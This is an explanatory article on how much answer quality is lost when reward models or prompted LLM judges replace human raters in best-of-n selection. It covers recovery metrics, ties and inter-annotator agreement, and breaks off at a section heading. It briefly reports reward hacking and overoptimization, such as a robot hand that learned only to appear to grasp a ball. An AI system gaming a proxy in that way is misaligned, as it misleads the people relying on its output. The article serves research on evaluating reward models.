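# How Much Quality Is Lost When a Learned Reward Model Replaces Human Judges

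## Choosing the best of several answers, with people or with a model

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a ranker compares them, and the user sees only the one ranked best. The ranker can be a person, but more often it is a reward model, a second model trained on past human choices to predict which answers people prefer. A reward model is quick and cheap, but it sometimes picks an answer that a person would have passed over, and each time some quality is lost. The size of the loss depends on the reward model, the people it learned from, and the number of answers it ranks.

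### Best-of-n, step by step

A language model builds its answer in small pieces, drawing each at random from the likely continuations. Two runs on the same question usually give different answers, and one is often better than the other. Best-of-n uses this variation by sampling n answers from the model and returning the one the ranker puts first. The language model itself doesn't change. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computation on a single query.

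Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is excellent, though the ranker still has to identify it. If one answer in ten is excellent, four samples contain at least one excellent answer 34% of the time, sixteen samples 81% of the time, and sixty-four samples more than 99% of the time.

Take an invented case with n = 4. The question is how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk.

| Answer | Text | Reward model's score |
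|---|---|---|
| A | Six and a half minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. | 1.1 |
| B | It depends how you like it. | −0.7 |
| C | Three paragraphs on egg size, altitude and pan shape, with "six to seven minutes" near the end. | 1.4 |
| D | Twelve minutes. | −1.2 |

A person who reads all four answers picks A. The reward model scores C highest, so the user gets C. The loss is small because C is padded but correct. If D had scored highest, the user would have ended up with a hard egg.

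A real reward model has shown a preference for length like the one in this example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models at OpenAI on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They had people make small edits that improved a summary, and checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. Across all edits, their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). The gap was much larger for edits that made the summary shorter, where people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%.

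### Building a reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Stiennon and colleagues released a set of 64,832 comparisons.

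The reward model is built from an ordinary language model. A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next piece of text. The builder replaces this layer with a "head" that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. In the version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the list has 4,096 entries, so the head is tiny compared with the rest of the network. According to Lambert, the head usually uses the list from the last token, the final piece of text, when the network has processed both the prompt and the whole answer.

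To train on comparisons, the builder needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers one answer to another at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

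−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the egg example, the person chose A over C, but the reward model scored A at 1.1 and C at 1.4. The difference is −0.3, and σ(−0.3) is about 0.43, so the model gave the person's choice a 43% chance. The loss is −log 0.43, or about 0.85, using the natural logarithm. A 50% chance would have given a loss of 0.69. Training on this pair raises A's score and lowers C's. If the scores move to 1.5 and 0.9, the probability rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. A margin of 3 gives a loss of only 0.05 when the order is correct and 3.05 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes change the parameters most. Training updates all the parameters, including those of the original language model, and builders usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

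The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the egg question changes nothing. This is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. Relative rewards are enough for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but selecting across prompts is less safe. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four answers each. Taking the top answer in each row gives one answer per prompt. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, and that selection depends on differences between prompts that the comparisons never determined.

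The usual training data also leave out how much better the preferred answer was. Some labelers record the strength of a preference, but most builders keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta included preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale.

### Scores, written verdicts and prompted judges

A scalar reward model has a head that outputs a single number, and "reward model" usually means this kind. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training automatic judges, compares it with two other families.

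One kind of judge is a general language model that has not been trained for the task. The developer writes instructions, pastes in the question and two answers, and asks for a verdict. A widely copied set of instructions, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and to finish with A, B or a tie. Such instructions do not fully prevent bias, and *RightDiff* describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts.

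The remaining family is the generative reward model, which also writes its verdict as text but has been trained to judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it decides between two stories. Training raised its agreement with their reference judge, a larger model, from 60.0% to 83.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

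The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts prompted judges as the most common generative reward models, so the same system can be called a judge or a generative reward model. A written verdict can be inspected, whereas a scalar score is opaque, a weakness that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists first. However, Lambert finds that generative judges still tend to score lower than scalar models on tests built for reward models. They are also less convenient for choosing among many answers. A scalar model reads each answer once and the highest score wins, whereas a judge that compares pairs needs a tournament.

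### What the job would cost with people

People need a tournament too. Suppose a developer wants the best of 64 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts.

| Task | Comparisons per prompt | For 10,000 prompts | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the winner by knockout | 63 | 630,000 | $630,000 |
| Put all 64 in order (merge sort, at most) | 321 | 3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Compare every pair | 2,016 | 20.2 million | $20.2 million |

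The $1 figure is Lambert's order-of-magnitude estimate for one piece of human preference data in 2026. He treats it as a minimum, and some prompts cost more than $10. A verdict from a prompted frontier model costs less than a cent. The table also counts only one verdict per comparison, which is optimistic because people often disagree about the same pair. At two minutes per comparison, even the knockout would take 21,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. Users also won't wait while a labeler reads 64 answers.

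A scalar reward model does the same job with 640,000 scores and no new human work, because people compared answers once, earlier, to provide its training data. Stiennon and colleagues released about a tenth as many comparisons as the knockout needs, and a reward model trained on them can rank answers to new prompts indefinitely. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues report that the human work took thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of their own time for quality control.

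### Imitating people, and getting what people want

A reward model that replaces people may choose differently from them, as when it picks C where the labeler picked A. There is also a gap between what labelers choose and what the developer or the user really wants, and it existed before anyone trained a reward model. Suppose answer D had been long and confident, and a labeler who never cooks had chosen it. A reward model that copied this labeler perfectly would also choose D, even though following D would still produce a hard egg. The model would get full marks on any test that uses labelers as the reference judge, the judge whose verdict counts as true quality.

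Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish these two problems. Their example of labelers going wrong is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Stiennon and colleagues describe an early case in language work, a previous project that produced summaries its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking labelers' choices against their own. They defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they had no time to make all the comparisons themselves. The reward model was therefore imitating labelers who were already standing in for the researchers.

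More comparisons from the same labelers can bring a reward model closer to those labelers. They do nothing about mistakes the labelers share.

### A larger model as the reference judge

Even the gap between a reward model and its labelers is expensive to measure. Estimating how often people prefer one answer to another takes many labels, the effects are small, and tracing how quality changes as n grows means repeating the measurement at many values of n. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. They treated this "gold" reward model's scores as the truth.

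The procedure follows the one used with human judges, but the gold model takes their place. It labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scores higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from those labels, with a tenth of them held back for testing. Each smaller model is a proxy, or stand-in, for the gold model. The proxy then picks the answer it scores highest from n new ones, and the gold model scores that pick. Because gold scores cost almost nothing, Gao and colleagues could test best-of-n up to n = 60,000.

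Other studies used the same method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they tested on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) paired a 7-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 70 and 160 million. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of the problem rely on synthetic judges, and its own more realistic test used GPT-4o in place of human judges.

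The gold model is normally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the gold model should be one the proxy cannot fully copy. The size difference ensures some gap between the two models, but it does not make that gap resemble the one between a reward model and people.

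There are reasons to doubt the resemblance. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person is. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge and all the proxies come from the same model family, Qwen3, and the gold judge clearly favored one of two ways of training a judge. No people read the resulting stories, but when a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared a sample of them, it preferred the gold judge's favorite in 42 of 80 cases, close to the 40 expected by chance.

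A gold model is also more consistent than people are, which can change which method wins. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, ran the same kind of experiment with human preferences, with simulated judges whose verdicts were deliberately varied, and with plain GPT-4 verdicts. Optimizing harder against the reward model eventually made answers worse (overoptimization) with the human and the varied judges, but not with plain GPT-4. With plain GPT-4, best-of-1024 also came out far ahead of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in sharp disagreement with the human data. Aouad and colleagues tested noise by drawing the training labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of them, and their main trend held. But random flips resemble the errors of careless labelers, not a bias that labelers share, such as a liking for long answers,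 and a test with human preferences remains future work.

Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the setup leaves out the gap between labelers' judgments and what is really wanted. The setup does address the gap between the proxy and the labelers, but its estimate of the loss likely has errors in both directions. Tendencies shared by the proxy and the gold model make the loss look smaller than it would with human judges, while using a proxy a hundred times smaller than the gold model may make it look larger. The general shape of the results is more trustworthy than the amounts, because Stiennon and colleagues, who used human judges, also found that summaries improved under light optimization and got worse under heavy optimization.

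## Measuring how much quality the model's choices lose

A reward model can agree with the reference judge on nearly every pair of answers and still fail to pick the best answer, or disagree on half of all pairs and still pick it. The reported loss therefore depends on the measure. Builders most often report accuracy on pairs, but what matters to the user is the quality of the answer the model picks.

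### Four measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the proxy prefers the same answer as the reference judge. It is easy to compute because preference data already come in pairs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the proxy picks the candidate the reference judge ranks first. With four candidates, picking at random would give 25%.

Within-prompt correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. For each prompt, the calculation subtracts the average proxy score from every answer's score and the average quality from every answer's quality, then correlates the remaining values across all prompts. A proxy's ability to predict which prompts tend to receive good answers therefore doesn't raise its correlation.

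Recovery measures the loss itself. It divides the proxy's gain over random choice by the gain from perfect selection:

recovery = (quality of proxy's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best candidates − quality of random picks)

Each term is an average over prompts. Random choice scores 0%, perfect selection scores 100%, and a proxy that does worse than chance scores below 0%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call this ratio the "normalised drop ratio" in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.

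The egg question shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the reference judge is a panel of cooks who rate answer A (six and a half minutes) at 0.9, C (long but correct) at 0.7, B ("it depends") at 0.3 and D (twelve minutes) at 0.1. Picking an answer at random gives an average rating of 0.5. The first row below is the reward model from the original example, and the other three are invented. All four models give the scores 1.4, 1.1, −0.7 and −1.2, but to different answers.

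| Order of answers, highest score first | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Picks the best? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 83% | 0.95 | No | 50% |
| A, C, D, B | 83% | 0.92 | Yes | 100% |
| A, D, B, C | 50% | 0.01 | Yes | 100% |
| D, A, C, B | 50% | −0.01 | No | −100% |

The first two models each get one pair out of six wrong, but the one that swaps the top two answers loses half of the available gain, while the one that swaps the bottom two loses none. The last two models do no better than chance on pairs, yet one picks the best answer and the other picks the hard egg. Pairwise accuracy misses these differences because it treats every wrong ordering as equally harmful, a limitation that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also points out for reinforcement learning.

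Looking at a single prompt exaggerates how poorly pairwise accuracy predicts recovery. Over thousands of prompts, harmless and serious mistakes average out, and pairwise accuracy does predict recovery if the mistakes follow a regular pattern.

### From accuracy to quality lost

The simplest pattern is a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Among the answers to one prompt, scores and quality both follow a bell curve, and quality rises with the score along a straight line, with some noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality within the prompt and ρ the correlation between score and quality. Measure both in standard deviations from the prompt's average, and call the results s for score and q for quality. Then

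q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · z

where z is normal noise that has nothing to do with s.

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest s. Since s carries no information about z, the noise in the chosen answer averages zero, and its expected quality is simply ρ times its expected score. That expected score is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written here as m(n). It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.34 for sixty-four. Converting back to the original units of quality gives

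expected gain = ρ · σ · m(n)

A perfect ranker would pick the highest q and gain σ · m(n). Dividing the model's gain by this amount gives ρ, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for every n. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, derives the same result as a baseline for experiments described below.

Pairwise accuracy follows from the same assumption. For two answers to one prompt, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation ρ, and the proxy is right when both differences have the same sign. Picture a random point on a flat surface, equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. Two correlated normal variables behave like the point's positions along two axes separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The signs differ only when the point falls in one of two wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full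 circle of 2π. The proxy is therefore wrong with probability θ/π, which gives

pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula for converting accuracy back to ρ is ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). The table applies the conversion, with gains in units of σ. Its last column gives the number of candidates a perfect ranker would need to match the proxy's gain from 64.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ, and so recovery | Gain, best-of-4 | Gain, best-of-64 | Perfect ranker needs about |
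|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2 to 3 |
| 66.7% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.17 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.38 | 7 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 13 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.90 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.23 | 47 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.34 | 64 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 ranks two out of three pairs correctly. Using it to choose from 64 candidates improves quality by 1.17σ, about as much as a perfect ranker achieves with five. Sampling more answers can make up for a weak ranker, but it takes many more.

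The same conversion can estimate how much quality is lost by replacing a person with a reward model. Suppose a person picks the truly better answer in 80% of pairs and a reward model does so in 75%. Their correlations with true quality are 0.81 and 0.71, so the reward model's gain is about 13% smaller than the person's, whether it ranks four candidates or sixty-four. The 80% and 75% both have to measure agreement with true quality, because agreement with another person's verdict also reflects the noise in that verdict.

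A five-point drop in accuracy loses more of the gain when accuracy is already low. A drop from 95% to 90% loses 4% of the gain, while a drop from 60% to 55% loses about half.

The proxy's own scores are a poor guide to the gain in quality. Wen and colleagues treat the proxy score as true quality plus independent normal noise. Under that assumption, when the average score of the chosen answers rises, their average quality rises by only ρ² times as much, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, a one-point rise in score corresponds to a quarter-point rise in quality.

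### The assumptions behind the formula

The most important assumption is that quality changes linearly with score, because this has to hold even for the highest scores. With 64 candidates, the chosen answer typically scores more than two standard deviations above average, where the proxy had few training examples. If scores that high come mostly from the proxy's errors, quality can fall as n grows, which is impossible under the formula when ρ is positive. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports such a fall on grade-school math problems, where the accuracy of a reward model's picks peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at n = 512.

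The bell curves matter because the two maxima cancel only if score and quality have distributions of the same shape. Quality that is simply right or wrong breaks this condition, but recovery can still stay roughly constant. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used correctness checks as the reference judge. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. The paper's selector, which filters candidates and then compares the survivors in pairs, reached 76.4%, a recovery of 78.3%. On the math benchmark GSM-Plus, recovery stayed between roughly 77% and 80% as the number of candidates grew.

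Sunkaraneni and colleagues also improved a selector while keeping the candidates fixed. When they gave it more information about the software, its accuracy on pairs rose from 4 to 9 percentage points above chance, and recovery rose from 24% to 40%. The formula predicts recovery of 13% and 28%, so it is about right on the size of the improvement but too low on both levels, perhaps because their method can combine several votes on each pair.

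The derivation also assumes that ρ and σ are the same for every prompt. If they vary, recovery becomes an average of ρ weighted by σ, so prompts whose answers differ most in quality count most. A proxy that does well only where the answers are nearly equal in quality will recover less than its average correlation suggests.

Finally, the formula assumes that the proxy never gives two answers the same score. Many prompted judges do so constantly.

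### Moderate agreement, poor choices

Landesberg tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous language models. Two of the four answers to each prompt came from the same setup of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. A third came from that model with different instructions, and the fourth came from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A fifth answer, deliberately bad, served as a control. A prompted language model, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, served as the judge and scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg broke ties for first place at random.

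| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Top-1 accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |

A common way to check a judge is global correlation, which pools all answers to all prompts. A judge with a respectable-looking global correlation of 0.47 captured only about a fifth of the gain that perfect picks would have achieved over random ones. Landesberg's averages imply that quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.76 for random picks, 0.78 for the judge's picks and 0.85 for perfect picks.

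The global figure is much higher because quality varies more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in reference quality and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is better. These shares imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

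In this experiment, Landesberg used scores stored with the data as the reference labels and collected no new human choices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a benchmark with the same five sources of answers, in which GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. If Landesberg used those labels, the main result compares one language model with another and involves no people. It would also be strange for GPT-5 to agree so weakly with its own earlier scores, and in a smaller test of 40 prompts GPT-5 recovered 79.8%. It is safer to treat the 21% as the result of one weak scoring setup than as a measure of what GPT-5 can do. The gap between global and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on which model was the judge.

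### What ties cost

The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons, compared with 16.1% for the reference labels. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's top score. Landesberg illustrates the loss with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the user gets one at random, with an average quality of 0.74.

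Pairwise accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. When tied pairs are excluded, the judge agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs, which the formula converts to a predicted recovery of 53%. Counting each tie as half right lowers accuracy to 55.2% and predicted recovery to 16%. The measured recovery was 21%, much closer to the second prediction, so an accuracy that omits ties can make a judge look more than twice as useful as it is.

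The number of available scores seems to be a small part of the problem. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, though cutting it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. A likelier cause is that the judge gave most decent answers one of a few high scores. When Landesberg averaged five scores from the judge for each answer on a sample of 500 prompts, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the picks became only three points more accurate. Many of the ties had hidden real uncertainty about which answer was better.

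Recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't help either, because the same answer still wins and tied answers stay tied. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, global correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

### Comparing answers side by side

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still identify the better one when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using the same judge to score answers separately and to compare them directly.

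| Method, best-of-2 | Tied pairs | Agreement on decided pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that the separate scores had left tied. In 3,662 of those pairs the reference labels favored one answer, and the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. It was right more often when the difference in quality was large (94.1%) than when it was small (66.3%). The 7,000 pairs include 500 that match a normal answer with a deliberately bad one. These raise the recovery of both methods, but the comparison between the methods is fair because both judged the same pairs.

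The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs for each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, separate scores recovered 26.2% and comparisons 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, separate scores recovered 79.8% and comparisons 68.6%. Comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. In an earlier best-of-4 trial, comparisons had recovered 51.3% and separate scores 20.7%, but almost none of the prompts in that trial had all six pairs.

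These samples are small, and the two judges in the strict test may have had less room to improve, since GPT-5's separate scores already worked well. Still, a developer cannot assume that a method that works better with two candidates will also work better with four.

### Easy candidates inflate every measure

Adding the deliberately bad answer to the evaluation made the same judge look far better.

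| Candidates | Global correlation | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four serious answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the bad answer added | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge's ability to choose among the serious answers had not changed. The average rose because the judge agreed with the reference on 98.2% of the pairs that included the bad answer.

Recovery rises too, even though it measures the loss directly, because a bad candidate lowers the average quality of the random picks that serve as the baseline. For example, a judge that chooses at random among four answers with quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 has a recovery of zero. If a fifth answer with quality 0.1 is added and the judge always avoids it, the judge's picks still average 0.8, but random picks now average 0.66, so recovery rises to 58%. A recovery figure therefore applies only to candidates like those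 in the test. If a reward model will rank several samples from one good language model, the test should use such samples.

### Checking the formula against five judges

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. If the simple formula were exact, the within-prompt correlation in each row would equal the recovery.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery | Tied pairs |
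|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% | 60.7% |

The formula predicts recovery surprisingly well for judges that tie so often. It is off by about 3.5 percentage points on average and 6 at worst, and its predictions are slightly too high in four of the five cases. Global correlation would have overstated recovery by 11 to 23 points.

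Estimating recovery from pairwise accuracy works much less well. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the reference on 77.7% of untied pairs, slightly more than GPT-5.2 (76.5%), but its recovery was 22 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4 left more than twice as many pairs tied as GPT-5.2 did.

Other tests gave mixed results. On 512 math prompts, where the reference judge was a correctness check, within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%, as the formula predicts. On 300 prompts from the reward model benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. The most worrying mismatch came from the test closest to ordinary best-of-n, which used four samples from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. Correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. That pilot had just 24 prompts, too few to tell whether the formula fails in this setting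 or the result was due to chance.

For planning, Landesberg estimates that best-of-4 needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the available gain and 0.76 to recover three quarters. The formula gives 0.50 and 0.75 for the same two targets.

All of these judges are prompted language models, not reward models. Trained reward models rarely give two answers the same score, as Wen and colleagues note, so they should avoid most of the damage from ties. Their scores can still track the reference's differences between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. Global correlation is even less suitable for reward models, because their scores are not comparable across prompts.

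Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each one as the gold model for the other nine. With best-of-1280, pairwise accuracy correlated with recovery at 0.75. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes recovered quite different amounts, and some fell far from the curve expected under normal noise. With one gold model, true quality hardly declined as n grew, but with another it declined for nearly every proxy.

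Accuracy works better for sorting a wide range of reward models. Across 113 of them, average scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-n performance on other tasks, which makes the scores useful for ruling out weak candidates. Estimating the loss from a particular reward model requires measuring recovery directly, on the kind of answers it will rank.

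## How reliable human judges are, and when a model matches one

Two people comparing the same pair of answers often choose differently, and the same person may choose differently a few days later. No reward model can agree with such inconsistent judges all the time, so a figure like 70% agreement means little unless it is compared with inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which people agree with one another.

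### How often people agree

In an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers hired through Scale AI did best-of-4 selection by hand, choosing the best of four texts from the same language model. In one task, they chose the most positive and happy continuation of a passage from a book. In another, they chose the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the paper's authors then answered a sample of the same questions.

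| Who chose | Same pick, sentiment | Same pick, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |

Even the authors, who had designed the tasks, picked the same winner only about 60% of the time. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but its appendix, which the table follows, gives them as the agreement between pairs of labelers. Either way, both figures are well below the authors' agreement with each other. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the disagreement as much to the task as to the people doing it. Honest labelers disagree about which flaw is worse when one summary is accurate but clumsy and another is fluent but leaves something out.

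People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change, so not every mismatch was a reversal.

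How ties are counted can greatly change an agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two language-model judges compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. Human agreement is therefore 44% if a tie against a preference counts as disagreement, and 90% if it doesn't. A language model and a person gave the same verdict in about 64% of cases, more often than two people did, and the two models gave the same verdict in 82%.

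In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses and agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Noise in ratings this consistent can't explain much of an automatic judge's disagreement with them. But the correlation is calculated across all the responses, so large differences between good and bad ones raise it. The same nine people might agree far less when choosing between two similar answers to one prompt.

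Similar answers also cause problems in tournaments. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified annotators were often inconsistent on complex, high-quality responses, and that their choices sometimes formed loops. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer is the best, and the winner of a knockout depends on which two are compared first.

### One labeler, one reward model and a group

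After the trouble in Ziegler's project, Stiennon and colleagues put far more effort into selecting, training and monitoring their labelers. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them to complete a training course, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. They then rated their preference on a nine-point scale. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement and dismiss the weakest performers.

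The table shows how often two judges preferred the same summary in a pair of Reddit summaries, excluding pairs where either judge had no preference. The summaries came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries but not on human comparisons. The reward model has 6.7 billion parameters, and the group's choice is the most common one among at least three labelers.

| Judges compared | Agreement | Standard error |
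|---|---|---|
| Labeler and labeler | 68.6% | 1.7 |
| Labeler and reward model | 70.8% | 1.8 |
| Labeler and group | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| Group and reward model | 72.5% | 3.8 |
| Researcher and researcher | 73.4% | 4.1 |
| Researcher and labeler | 77.7% | 2.1 |
| Researcher and reward model | 78.0% | 3.9 |
| Researcher and group | 84.4% | 3.3 |

The reward model agreed with researchers as often as a single labeler did, and it agreed with labelers slightly more often than labelers agreed with each other. A group of labelers did better than either the model or a single labeler.

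A group of labelers is more accurate than one labeler because many individual mistakes are accidents. If one of three labelers misreads a sentence, the other two can outvote the mistake. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Training a reward model averages out accidents in a similar way. The model learns patterns that hold across thousands of comparisons and can't reproduce every slip, so it can end up more accurate than the people it imitates. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, trace this finding to a 1970 psychology study, in which simple models trained to mimic experts' predictions outperformed the experts. The reward model's remaining mistakes are mostly not accidents, though. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it three times and taking a majority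 vote doesn't improve accuracy.

The formula from the previous section converts these percentages into shares of the available quality gain. With a researcher as the reference judge, a labeler's choices would recover about 76% of that gain, the reward model's choices 77%, and the group's 88%. The researchers' own noise lowers all three figures, but if it is independent, it lowers them by the same proportion and leaves their ratios unchanged. On these numbers, replacing one labeler with the reward model loses no quality, and replacing the group loses about 13% of the group's gain. Given the standard errors, the second loss could be anywhere from zero to about a third.

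A fair comparison between one rater and a group must leave that rater out of the group, as Stiennon and colleagues did. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, reports that a single rater matches a panel of five 74.1% of the time, and treats a model that reaches this figure as equal to an average annotator. But it calculates the figure by dividing the larger number of votes by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Five raters choosing at random would score about 69% by this method, so a model that only equals 74.1% on this dataset may be predicting a panel whose members barely agree.

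### Where the model's errors differ from a person's

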